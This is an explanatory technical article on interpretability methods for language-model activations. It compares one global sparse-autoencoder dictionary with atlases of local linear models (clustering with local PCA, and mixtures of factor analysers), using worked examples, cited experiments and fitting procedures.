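# Mixtures of local linear models as alternatives to one global feature dictionary for neural network activations

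## One dictionary everywhere or a separate linear model for each region

In interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, a *mixture of local linear models* describes a network's internal states by dividing the space of those states into regions and fitting a small linear model to each. The more common approach uses a *global dictionary*, one long list of directions that applies to every state. Both turn a vector of several thousand numbers into a description short enough for a person to read. They rest on different assumptions about how the network arranges information, and they support different conclusions when the same label appears in two places.

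### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an *activation*. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Researchers mostly take activations from the *residual stream*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so its value at any layer is the token's input vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point.

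Nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect coordinate 1,207 to mean anything by itself. Researchers look for meaning along directions instead, and they expect a great many of them. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a model encodes far more features than it has dimensions, a feature being an internal representation that corresponds to some recognisable concept. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so they have to make do with being nearly perpendicular. One neuron then takes part in many unrelated features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (This is still a hypothesis. Neurons of this mixed kind can also arise in networks that have dimensions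 to spare.)

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling such features apart. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, two equations define it:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset. The encoder E is a matrix that computes one score for each of n dictionary entries, with n usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x. The TopK rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The n columns of the decoder D are directions in activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the offset plus the k chosen directions, each scaled by its score. Training minimises only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs replaced the TopK rule with a cut-off at zero and added a penalty on the total size of the scores. That penalty needs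 tuning, and it shrinks every score towards zero, even those that should be large.

Three numbers usually describe how well an SAE does.

- *L0* is the average number of dictionary entries active on one activation. A TopK SAE fixes it in advance at k.
- *Mean squared error* is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess.
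- *Loss recovered* measures the effect on the language model. The experimenter puts x̂ in place of x, lets the model carry on, and records how badly it now predicts the next token. The score is (L_zero − L_x̂) / (L_zero − L_x), where L_x is the model's ordinary loss, L_x̂ the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, damages the model so much that almost anything does better. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million entries, scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Mean squared error can also mislead. As they also point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry could reconstruct every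 activation perfectly by placing directions everywhere, and it would explain nothing. Local models have the same problem, since adding regions can lower the error.

A global dictionary is attractive because a feature is supposed to mean the same thing wherever it fires. Each feature is one fixed vector, so a researcher can label it once, search a whole corpus for it, compare its strength in a contract with its strength in a recipe, and add it to activations in any context to push the model towards the concept. This fits Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts.

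The dictionary guarantees only that a feature's *vector* stays the same. Its meaning sometimes changes, so whether it holds has to be tested. In *feature absorption*, for example, an entry for "starts with S" may not activate on the token "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also often share fewer than half of their features. Still, the dictionary gives researchers a common vocabulary to start from, while with separate local models they have to construct one.

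### Regions, charts and atlases

The language of local models comes from geometry. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for methods that estimate dimension, defines it in the usual way, through local patches that can be mapped onto flat space. A road atlas similarly shows the round Earth on flat pages.

A *region* is a part of activation space that has its own linear model. A *chart* is a region together with its centre and its own coordinate axes, and an *atlas* is a collection of charts that together cover the activations. The terms "chart" and "atlas" are borrowed loosely from geometry, where neighbouring charts must also overlap, with a smooth rule for translating coordinates from one to the next. Fitting a linear model to each region does not supply those rules.

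Whatever the method of fitting, the description of an activation in region k has the form

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖzₖ

where μₖ is the *centroid*, the mean of the region; the columns of Wₖ are the region's local directions; and zₖ holds the activation's coordinates along them. In words: go to the centre of the region, then move a little way along the local axes. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use up to 32,000 regions with ten local directions each, which they fit as a mixture of factor analysers (a probability model made of many low-dimensional Gaussians). A simpler recipe clusters the activations and then runs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, inside each cluster. Another trains a router that sends each activation to one of several small SAEs, so that a sparse local dictionary takes the place of a few dense axes.

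An SAE has one offset for all activations, and its features are directions from that shared origin. The main novelty of the mixture is that each region has its own centroid, which is a point in activation space. An activation's description therefore has two parts, the label k and the local coordinates zₖ, and the label may contain much of the information.

### Evidence that activations are locally simple

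Local models make sense if activations fall into clusters and vary in only a few ways within each cluster. The evidence for clusters is decent. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took sets of 10,000 passages that each end in a noun and varied the number of different nouns in a set from one to 10,000. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all the nearest neighbours of a noun's activation were other occurrences of the same noun. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the more varied sets, still far above chance. So the clusters exist, but in many layers a tight cluster may be little more than one word in different sentences.

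Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied 11 models at a coarser grain, using six scientific topics. They found that high-level meaning lies in low-dimensional subspaces and that flat boundaries separate the topics, more cleanly in deeper layers. The result supports the picture of low-dimensional clusters and is often cited in favour of local models. But a flat boundary between two topics also defines a single global direction, perpendicular to the boundary, so the result is equally consistent with a global dictionary.

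*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) applied PCA within clusters of word representations and reports that the clusters did not necessarily share their dominant directions. If they all did, a single set of axes with many centres would be enough. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, and for most tokens the weights were similar across different language models. This hints that local structure is more than an accident of one training run. However, these embeddings are the model's input, and the residual stream many layers later could be arranged quite differently.

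It is harder to say how few dimensions each region needs. The usual measure is *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which data vary. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, estimated it separately for each text excerpt, from the excerpt's 1,000 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 15,000. In the models Pythia, Qwen and Apertus, the average rose from the early to the intermediate layers and then fell or levelled off. Within a single layer, the estimates also varied widely between excerpts, and 46 simple properties of the text, such as sentence length and the proportion of pronouns, accounted for between a quarter and just over half of this variation, depending on the model and layer. An atlas that gives every region the same number of axes will therefore give some regions too many and others too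 few.

These estimates also depend on neighbourhood size, so a claim that activations are "locally low-dimensional" is incomplete without it. A thousand neighbours out of 15,000 is not an especially small neighbourhood, and Domenichelli and colleagues acknowledge that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. Osman and colleagues show how much neighbourhood size can matter when a dataset contains m occurrences of each word and the estimator uses k neighbours. While k is smaller than m, the neighbours can all be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate then measures how that word's activations vary with context. Once k reaches m, the neighbourhood starts to include other words, and from k = 2m the estimate describes how the whole vocabulary is arranged. In a simple comparison, nouns appeared to occupy a higher-dimensional space than prepositions, but the order reversed with 25 words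 of each kind and 400 occurrences per word.

A low intrinsic dimension does not mean that a few straight axes are enough, either. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since a single number (the angle) fixes a point on it, but no straight line fits it closely. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day that falls a given number of days after another.

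A feature of this kind is called *irreducible* if, roughly, no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because one could treat them as two separate features. The coordinates of a point on a circle are dependent, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

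An SAE handles a circular feature awkwardly. Two dictionary entries could in principle span the circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which training for sparsity discourages. Training instead tends to produce many similar entries spaced around the circle, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that they belong together. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping entries that point in similar directions. Their finding does not by itself justify a separate model for each region because, as they note, these features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. A global dictionary could therefore represent them if its entries included planes as well as lines.

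### A worked example on the circle

If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a model can describe each point with only one coordinate along a straight line, the best single line runs through the centre. It misses all the variation perpendicular to it, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.5.

Now cut the circle into four equal arcs and give each arc its own centroid and its own line. For an arc that extends an angle α to either side of its midpoint, the centroid lies at distance sin α / α from the circle's centre, just inside the arc. The best local line is parallel to the tangent at the midpoint. It accounts for all the movement along the tangent, so the only error left comes from the arc's bulge:

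error = ½ + sin(2α)/(4α) − (sin α / α)²

With four arcs, α is π/4 and the error is about 0.0077. With eight arcs, the error is about 0.0005. For short arcs the error is close to α⁴/45, so doubling the number of arcs cuts it roughly sixteenfold. The low error is mostly due to the lines, since centroids alone would leave an error of 0.19 with four arcs and 0.05 with eight.

| Model of the circle | What describes one point | Mean squared error |
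|---|---|---|
| One global line | 1 coordinate | 0.5 |
| Four arcs, each with a centroid and a line | arc label and 1 coordinate | about 0.0077 |
| Eight arcs, each with a centroid and a line | arc label and 1 coordinate | about 0.0005 |
| Two global directions | 2 coordinates | 0 |

The last row complicates the case for local models, because two global directions reproduce the circle exactly, though they need a second coordinate. How much that extra coordinate matters depends on what counts as an active vector. An SAE with four entries, pointing right, up, left and down, has an error of about 0.18 if only one entry may be active at a time, which is more than twenty times the error of the four arcs. But the arc model also uses a centroid for every point. If the centroid counts as an active vector, the fair comparison is with the same SAE allowed two active entries, which has no error.

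For a curve in a plane, a local linear model saves at most one coordinate over a global description. The saving is larger when a curved set of activations spans dozens of dimensions but varies in only a few near any one point, because a global description needs every dimension the whole set spans.

The arcs have another drawback, which the error doesn't measure. A clockwise step points right at the top of the circle, down on the right-hand side, left at the bottom, and up on the left-hand side. Each of the four arcs has a good local axis for clockwise movement, but these axes are all different vectors in the surrounding space, and those on opposite sides of the circle are exact opposites. A researcher who found the clockwise direction at the top and added it to a point at the bottom would push that point anticlockwise.

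PCA leaves the sign of each local axis arbitrary, so a coordinate of +0.3 may mean a clockwise offset on one arc and an anticlockwise offset on the next. The charts must be aligned in a separate step before their coordinates can be compared. The two global directions need no such alignment. The clockwise direction still changes from point to point, but one rule gives it for the whole circle: at (a, b), a clockwise step points along (b, −a).

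To replace a global dictionary with an atlas of local linear models, a researcher first has to build the atlas by choosing the regions and fitting the axes in each. The next step is to compare its reconstruction with that of a dictionary of equal size, counting the centroids as part of the atlas. The researcher then has to find out whether a coordinate in one region corresponds to anything in another, and what sends an activation to a particular region, since a label like "region 412" explains little by itself. The last step is to intervene on the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the atlas predicts, because a model can fit activations closely and still divide them in a way the network doesn't use.

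## Building an atlas by clustering and local principal component analysis

The simplest recipe for an atlas, clustering followed by PCA in each cluster, is older than language models. Kambhatla and Leen (1997), in *Dimension Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis*, developed it on speech and image data, and it carries over to activations almost unchanged:

1. Choose a layer. Each layer needs its own atlas.
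2. Run the model on a large, varied collection of text and record a sample of its activations. Set some whole documents aside for testing, since tokens from one document tend to resemble each other.
3. Cluster the sample with k-means. The algorithm starts from K trial centroids, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its activations, and repeats until the assignments settle. This is *hard assignment*, meaning that each activation belongs to exactly one region.
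4. Run PCA in each cluster. Subtract the centroid μₖ, find the r perpendicular directions along which the cluster varies most, and store them, scaled to length 1, as the columns of Wₖ.
5. Reassign each activation to the chart that reconstructs it best, which may not be the chart with the nearest centroid.
6. Recompute the centroids and axes, then repeat steps 5 and 6 until the assignments stop changing.

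The procedure can stop after step 4. Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, fits PCA axes to clusters of Llama 3.2 3B's activations, then addresses the separate problem of aligning them.

Steps 5 and 6 never increase the total squared error on the sample. For a fixed set of points, the mean and the leading PCA directions give the best flat approximation of a given rank. Assigning each point to the chart that approximates it best then minimizes the total error for those charts. The procedure therefore always converges, but often to a mediocre solution that depends on the starting centroids. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

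### Nearest centroid or best reconstruction

Chart k reconstructs an activation x as μₖ + WₖWₖᵀ(x − μₖ), which is the closest point to x on the chart's flat surface. The squared error is

eₖ(x) = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖Wₖᵀ(x − μₖ)‖²

The first term is the squared distance to the centroid, the only quantity k-means uses to assign points. The second is the part of that squared distance that lies along the chart's axes. The local coordinates record this part exactly, so it adds no reconstruction error, but nearest-centroid assignment penalises it anyway. K-means therefore tends to split a long, thin cluster into several short pieces, even though one centroid and one axis would describe the whole cluster.

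Assignment by reconstruction has the opposite fault. A chart's line or plane extends forever, so it may pass close to points far from the data it was fitted to. Suppose charts A and B have centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 1), and each has a single horizontal axis. The point (10, 0) is ten units from A's centroid and one unit from B's, but it lies exactly on A's line. Step 5 therefore assigns the point to A, which reconstructs it perfectly, while B makes an error of 1.

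In *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, Tipping and Bishop (1999) fitted 12 flat charts to points on a hemisphere and kept the best of 100 runs. Some of the resulting regions were in separate pieces, because planes that cross beneath the surface can each fit several patches of it. This hardly matters for data compression, but it is a problem for interpretability, because a researcher who looks for a common theme among the examples in a region is assuming that they lie close together.

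### The original experiments

Kambhatla and Leen compared local PCA with global PCA and with five-layer autoencoders, neural networks that pass each input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. The error figures below come from their earlier conference paper, *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*. The speech data were 32 frequency measurements for each of 2,016 spoken vowels. Each method compressed the 32 measurements to two coordinates and was tested on speakers who were not in the training set. The image data were 160 photographs of 20 people's faces. Global PCA first reduced each photograph to 50 numbers, which each method then compressed to five.

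| Method | Test error, vowels | Test error, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Global PCA | 0.0060 | 0.458 |
| Best five-layer autoencoder | 0.0055 | 0.052 |
| Local PCA, nearest centroid | 0.0037 | 0.140 |
| Local PCA, best reconstruction | 0.0031 | 0.099 |

(The figures are squared errors divided by the mean squared length of the data vectors. The vowel figures look tiny partly because those vectors lie far from zero, so only comparisons within a column mean much.)

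On the vowels, local PCA with 45 regions had about half the error of global PCA, and assignment by reconstruction beat assignment by nearest centroid. Local PCA also trained in about 15 minutes, while the best autoencoder took 26 hours. On the faces, one autoencoder had the lowest error. The same kind of network scored 0.298 and 0.350 under two other training methods, so its success seems to have depended heavily on the optimiser. The face test set also contained only 20 photographs. The 1997 article concludes that local linear methods outperform the networks, which the vowel result supports well but the face result supports less.

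Both comparisons hold the number of coordinates equal but don't count the information in the region label. With 45 regions, the label carries up to 5.5 bits, which is a substantial addition to a description with only two coordinates.

### What a probability model adds

PCA describes a flat surface and does not define a probability for each point, so it gives no principled way to weigh a point's distance from the surface against its distance along it. Tipping and Bishop's *probabilistic PCA* provides one by modelling each region as a Gaussian that is wide along r directions and has the same small variance σ² in all the others. The best-fitting directions span the same subspace as ordinary PCA, and the best σ² is the average variance in the discarded directions. A mixture of these Gaussians has a single objective, the probability of the data, and maximising it fits the regions and the axes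 together.

How badly a point fits a region now depends on two terms:

E² = Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ + eₖ(x)/σ²

Here zⱼ is the point's coordinate along axis j and λⱼ is the region's variance along that axis. The first term penalizes distance from the chart's centre along its surface, and the second is the reconstruction error from before. In the example with two horizontal lines, let both regions have variance 4 along the axis and σ² = 0.25. The point (10, 0) then scores 100/4 = 25 for chart A and 1/0.25 = 4 for chart B. If the two regions are equally common, B is about 36,000 times more likely under the model, so the point is assigned to B.

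The assignment is also soft. Each point has a probability of belonging to each region, called the region's responsibility for that point, and these probabilities sum to 1 over the regions. Each region's centroid and axes are computed from all the points, weighted by responsibility. Tipping and Bishop suggest that this smoothing reduces overfitting, since points in neighbouring regions help to stabilize the estimates of a region's axes.

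Hard assignment by reconstruction had lower training error than the mixture on four of six datasets, as expected from a method that minimises exactly that quantity. The two were about equal on images of the handwritten digit 2. The mixture had lower reconstruction error on measurements from an oil pipeline, which fall into several disconnected clusters. Hard assignment had often settled on regions that straddled two separate clusters, and the mixture avoided those solutions because they have low probability. If activations are clustered in the same way, the pipeline data may be the most relevant of the six.

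For their image-compression test, they cut a photograph into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, trained on the left half and tested on the right. Every method was limited to half a bit per pixel, including any bits used to store the region label. The errors were 0.071 for global PCA, 0.062 for local PCA with hard assignment, and 0.057 for the mixture. The mixture, with 12 regions, therefore cut the error of global PCA by about a fifth, compared with about half on the vowels, though the data were different.

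In a space of several thousand dimensions, the assignments are probably much less soft than the theory implies. With 4,096 coordinates and r = 10, the second term of E² sums over 4,086 discarded directions and is about 4,086 for a typical member of a region. Switching to another chart with the same σ² and a 1% higher reconstruction error would increase E² by about 41, making that chart hundreds of millions of times less likely. The penalty for distance along the surface still matters for stray points like the one in the example, but few activations will be shared evenly between regions.

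### Choosing the number of regions and axes

An atlas stores one centroid and r axes per region, each a vector of d numbers, for a total of K × d × (r + 1). The largest setting that Shafran and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with d = 4,096, gives a realistic case:

32,000 × 4,096 × 11 ≈ 1.44 billion numbers

That is for one layer, and it is almost a fifth of the language model's parameter count. With 8,000 regions the total is about 360 million, and with 1,000 it is 45 million. Each activation uses only 11 of the stored vectors.

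The same 1.44 billion numbers could hold 352,000 centroids with no axes, or about 3,500 regions with 100 axes each. The best split depends on the shape of the data. More regions help where the activations curve, as on the one-dimensional circle. But if activations vary in ten directions around a point, halving the width of every region takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many regions, while giving each region an extra axis adds far fewer numbers. In practice, a researcher tries several values of K and r and compares the errors on held-out documents.

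Shafran and colleagues also found that increasing the number of regions, K, raised the share of narrow regions on Gemma-2-2B. These regions concentrate on one word or a fixed pattern of words. On Llama-3.1-8B, most regions remained broad even at K = 32,000, with themes such as films or emotions. The researchers had a language model compare each of 670 regions from atlases with K = 8,000 with its three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases, at least one neighbour had the same theme. K is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts, because a single concept often spreads over several regions.

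Shafran and colleagues gave every region the same rank, r = 10, as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping training tractable. Domenichelli and colleagues found that local dimension varies a good deal, so a varying rank should use the storage better. When the regions are fixed, adding an axis to one of them lowers the average error by the variance along that axis times the region's share of the data. One can therefore rank the candidate axes from all regions by this product and keep the top K × r. It is safer to vary the ranks only after the regions have settled, because a chart with more axes reconstructs almost everything better and will gain points from neighbouring regions during reassignment.

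A low rank can also discard information that the network uses to make its predictions. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) let each layer write to the residual stream only along the n directions of greatest variation for a given text. For one short passage on the meaning of life, n had to reach 1,886 out of 4,096 before the model predicted the passage as well as it did without the restriction. The experiment was a few days' work, and it does not measure the rank that one region needs, because it pooled all the layers and a whole text passes through many regions. Still, it suggests checking how a small r affects the model's predictions as well as the squared error.

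The *distance measure* affects the amount of computation as well as the shape of the regions. Finding the best reconstruction means comparing each activation with all K × (r + 1) stored vectors, which is 11 times the work of finding the nearest centroid when r = 10. A reasonable shortcut is to find the few dozen nearest centroids and compare reconstructions only among those, which also rules out most of the far-away planes that produce scattered regions. Activations can also be scaled to the same length before clustering, so that regions depend only on direction. Each activation's original length must then be stored separately if the atlas is to reconstruct the original activation.

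Researchers must decide how to handle outlier tokens before clustering. In many language models, the activation at the first position of a text has a far larger norm than the rest. K-means minimises squared distance, so a point 100 times as far from the centre as a typical one contributes 10,000 times as much to the total. A few such points can take up centroids of their own or tilt a region's axes. Most researchers drop them. The atlas then doesn't cover those tokens, and researchers should list them alongside any reconstruction score.

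### Signs that an atlas has failed

Tiny clusters are the easiest failure to miss because they lower the training error. A centroid and r axes can fit any r + 1 points exactly. Kambhatla and Leen also ran local PCA on all 160 faces with no test set, using 50 regions and five axes, and the error fell to 0.0009 with nearest-centroid assignment. That is about three faces per region, and five axes can fit six faces exactly, so the low error mostly reflects memorisation. Language-model atlases can have the same problem even though they have more data. Shafran and colleagues trained on 100 million activations, or about 3,100 per region at K = 32,000, but they ran the initial k-means on 4 million, or 125 per region. Fitting PCA directly to clusters of that size would mean estimating ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space from 125 points, and from far fewer in the smaller clusters. The minimum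 checks are to list the cluster sizes, merge or drop the smallest, and report errors only on held-out text.

Clusters that consist of a single token are easy to detect by counting the distinct tokens in each region. If most regions are like this, the region label adds little to what the input text already shows, but the local axes may still be informative. For example, Shafran and colleagues examined a narrow region whose centroid identifies the word "National" and whose axes separate the word's uses. Moving along one axis promotes words such as "League" and "Football", and moving along another promotes "Commission" and "Congress".

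Jumps at the boundaries between regions are harder to see in an average error. When the circle is cut into four arcs, the point (0.71, 0.71) lies on the boundary between the top and right-hand arcs. The top chart reconstructs it at (0.71, 0.90) and the right-hand chart at (0.90, 0.71). The two errors are equal, so the error does not change at the boundary, but the reconstruction jumps by 0.27 between points that may be arbitrarily close together. With eight arcs the jump shrinks to about 0.04. A jump can be no larger than the sum of the two charts' errors, so a more accurate atlas has smaller jumps. One can test for jumps by taking activations that two charts reconstruct almost equally well and measuring the distance between the two reconstructions. Large distances are a reason not to read meaning into a change of region between one token and the next.

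### Clustering as a way to find features

Clustering can suggest features even without the PCA step. An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to divide a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The experimenter left out the first token of every document and scaled the activations to equal length. Even the 64 large clusters were recognisable, with groups for verbs, place names and biomedical terms. Several of the smallest clusters were for different uses of the word "in", such as after a verb, in medical contexts or at the start of a sentence. Other splits were meaningless. One split of the verbs put "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

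To measure coherence, the experimenter gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and asked which set belonged together. The model chose correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% on the same test using features from an SAE with 65,536 entries.

That gap is weak evidence about which method finds better features. The snippets were the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 came from roughly 161,000 candidates, while an average SAE feature had only about 39, so its "best" 20 included many weak ones. The experimenter acknowledges this. The test also favors any kind of sameness, so a cluster containing only the word "in" would pass easily.

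The experimenter also replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with a rescaled cluster centroid. One prompt ended partway through a Java import statement, at the word "java", and the centroid came from a cluster for the package prefix "org". The model continued as if the last token had been "org". In another case, a centroid from a cluster of full stops made the model begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. Both centroids affected the output, but they did so by changing which token the model seemed to have just read, and an activation copied from any real "org" might well have done the same. To show that the cluster itself matters, the experimenter would need to compare its centroid with single activations from inside the cluster and with averages over groups that k-means did not choose.

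## Fitting a mixture of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) gives each coordinate of the activation its own noise level, whereas the mixture of probabilistic PCA models that Tipping and Bishop fitted assumes the same variance in every discarded direction.

### One factor analyser

A factor analyser describes a vector x of d numbers as

x = Wz + ε

The vector z holds r hidden *factors*, which are independent of one another and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The columns of W, one per factor, are the *loadings*. The noise ε is independent from one coordinate to the next, and its variances form the diagonal of a matrix Ψ. It follows that x has covariance

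C = WWᵀ + Ψ

Since Ψ is diagonal, any correlation between two coordinates must come from the factors. Every factor has variance 1, so a direction with a lot of variation has a long loading. In local PCA, every axis had length 1, and the amount of variation appeared in the coordinates along it instead.

A small example shows the effect of giving each coordinate its own noise level. Suppose the first two coordinates of x both follow one hidden quantity with variance 1, plus independent noise of variance 0.1 each, and the third coordinate is pure noise with variance 5. PCA with one axis picks the third coordinate, because its variance is greater than the 2.1 along the best direction in the other two. A factor analyser with one factor picks the direction (1, 1, 0) and assigns the third coordinate's variance to Ψ. The factor analyser is better for finding shared structure, but PCA gives a lower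 squared error. In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) name PCA's sensitivity to this sort of noise as one of its faults.

For activations the advantage is less clear. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, but a diagonal Ψ treats the coordinate axes as special. Rotating the whole activation space would only rotate the probabilistic PCA fit, whereas a factor analyser would generally find a different fit. But trained models often have a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest, and Ψ can account for that variance without using up a loading.

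### The mixture and its responsibilities

In a mixture, each region k has its own centroid μₖ and loadings Wₖ. It also has a *mixture weight* πₖ, the share of all activations that the model expects to come from it. To generate an activation, one would pick a region according to the weights, draw r factors, and add noise to μₖ + Wₖz. The density of an activation is therefore

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ), with Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

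where N(x; μ, C) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance C. Bayes' theorem then gives the responsibility of region k for x:

Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

One dimension is enough to see how this differs from picking the nearest centroid. Let regions A and B have equal weights. A has its centroid at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and B has its centroid at 5 and a standard deviation of 3. A point at 2 lies 2 from A and 3 from B. Apart from a constant that cancels, the two densities are

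A: exp(−2²/2) / 1 ≈ 0.135

B: exp(−1²/2) / 3 ≈ 0.202

B's responsibility is 0.202 / (0.135 + 0.202), or about 0.60, although the point is nearer to A. The point is two standard deviations from A and only one from B, which favours B by a factor of about 4.5. Dividing by 3 reduces this factor to about 1.5, because B's probability is spread over a wider stretch of the line. B's responsibility also depends on the weights, and would drop to 0.43 if A were twice as common as B.

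A has the higher responsibility only between about −3.1 and 1.8, and B has it everywhere else, including on the side of A away from B. A point at −4 goes to B, although it is 4 from A's centroid and 9 from B's. The region of a broad Gaussian can therefore surround that of a narrow one, and an analyst reading through B's members may find a few that have little in common with the rest.

Responsibilities also only compare regions with each other. At 20, B's responsibility is practically 1, even though the point is five standard deviations from B's centroid. Shafran and colleagues describe the same limitation in their MFAs, in which an activation unlike anything in the training text still goes to some region, even if no region fits it well. Adding regions improves coverage of the training data but doesn't guarantee coverage outside it. Checking p(x) itself is a sensible precaution, because it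 is tiny for such points. *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Gepperth, 2023) shows that MFAs trained on images can detect outliers.

The two regions in the one-dimensional example had different widths. In the MFAs of Shafran and colleagues, all regions share one Ψ, so their widths can differ only along their loadings, which cover ten directions per region in a space of several thousand. In all other directions, a cluster made of one token has the same noise as a cluster that covers a whole topic. Ghahramani and Hinton note that each region could have its own Ψ, although one could then no longer interpret Ψ as the noise of a measuring instrument. For 32,000 regions in Llama-3.1-8B, this would add about 131 million numbers and make the atlas 9% larger, which seems a small increase for the possible benefit.

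### Local coordinates and reconstruction

Once an activation has a region, its local coordinates follow. The factors are hidden, so the best one can do is their average value given x, the *posterior mean*:

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

Read from right to left, the formula takes the offset from the centroid, gives less weight to noisy coordinates, compares the result with each loading, and corrects for overlap between loadings. It also shrinks the estimate towards zero. With a single loading of length 2 and a noise variance of 1 in every coordinate, a point 5 units from the centroid along the loading gets ẑ = 2, so its reconstruction is only 2 × 2 = 4 units from the centroid. The model treats the remaining unit as noise.

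PCA would have reproduced all 5 units. An MFA's reconstruction is therefore not quite the closest point on its chart, and its squared error is slightly above the minimum possible on that chart. The gap is small when the loadings are large relative to the noise. To evaluate the chart itself, one can project onto it instead.

The full reconstruction averages over regions:

x̂ = Σₖ Rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

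In practice one term usually dominates the sum, for the same reasons that soft assignment is nearly hard in thousands of dimensions. Shafran and colleagues also write the sum as a single matrix product. The matrix has all the centroids and loadings as its columns (352,000 of them for K = 32,000 and r = 10), and it multiplies a vector of coefficients that are nearly all close to zero. In this form an MFA looks a lot like a global dictionary, except that its entries come in blocks of eleven, one centroid and its ten loadings, and the loadings can contribute only together with their centroid.

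Taken literally, these formulas would be hopeless to compute. The covariance Cₖ has almost 17 million entries when d = 4,096, and the density needs both its inverse and its determinant. Two standard identities, which Gepperth sets out, reduce the work to the r × r matrix Lₖ = I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ:

Cₖ⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹Wₖ Lₖ⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹

det Cₖ = det Lₖ × det Ψ

Ψ is diagonal, so it is trivial to invert, and with r = 10 the only other inversion is of a 10 × 10 matrix. The model also needs less storage. Unrestricted covariances for 32,000 regions would take about 270 billion numbers, while the loadings and Ψ take 1.3 billion.

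### Expectation-maximisation

Fitting the model means choosing the centroids, loadings, weights and noise variances that maximise the sum of log p(x) over the training activations. If the region and factors of every activation were known, ordinary linear regression would give the loadings, but the formulas above for the regions and factors depend on the loadings. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) therefore starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the regions and factors and updating the loadings.

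1. In the E-step, hold the parameters fixed. For every activation and every region, compute the responsibility, the posterior mean ẑₖ, and the average value of zzᵀ given the activation, which is Lₖ⁻¹ + ẑₖẑₖᵀ.
2. In the M-step, hold those quantities fixed. For each region, regress the activations on their factors, weighting each activation by the region's responsibility for it. Set each noise variance to what the regressions leave unexplained in that coordinate, and each mixture weight to the region's average responsibility.
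3. Repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

Ghahramani and Hinton append a constant 1 to the factors so that the same regression estimates both the loadings and the centroid, which is the intercept. The term Lₖ⁻¹ in the E-step measures how uncertain the factors remain once x is known. Without it, the regression would use coordinates that are too close to zero and therefore produce loadings that are too long, and the loadings would keep growing with each iteration.

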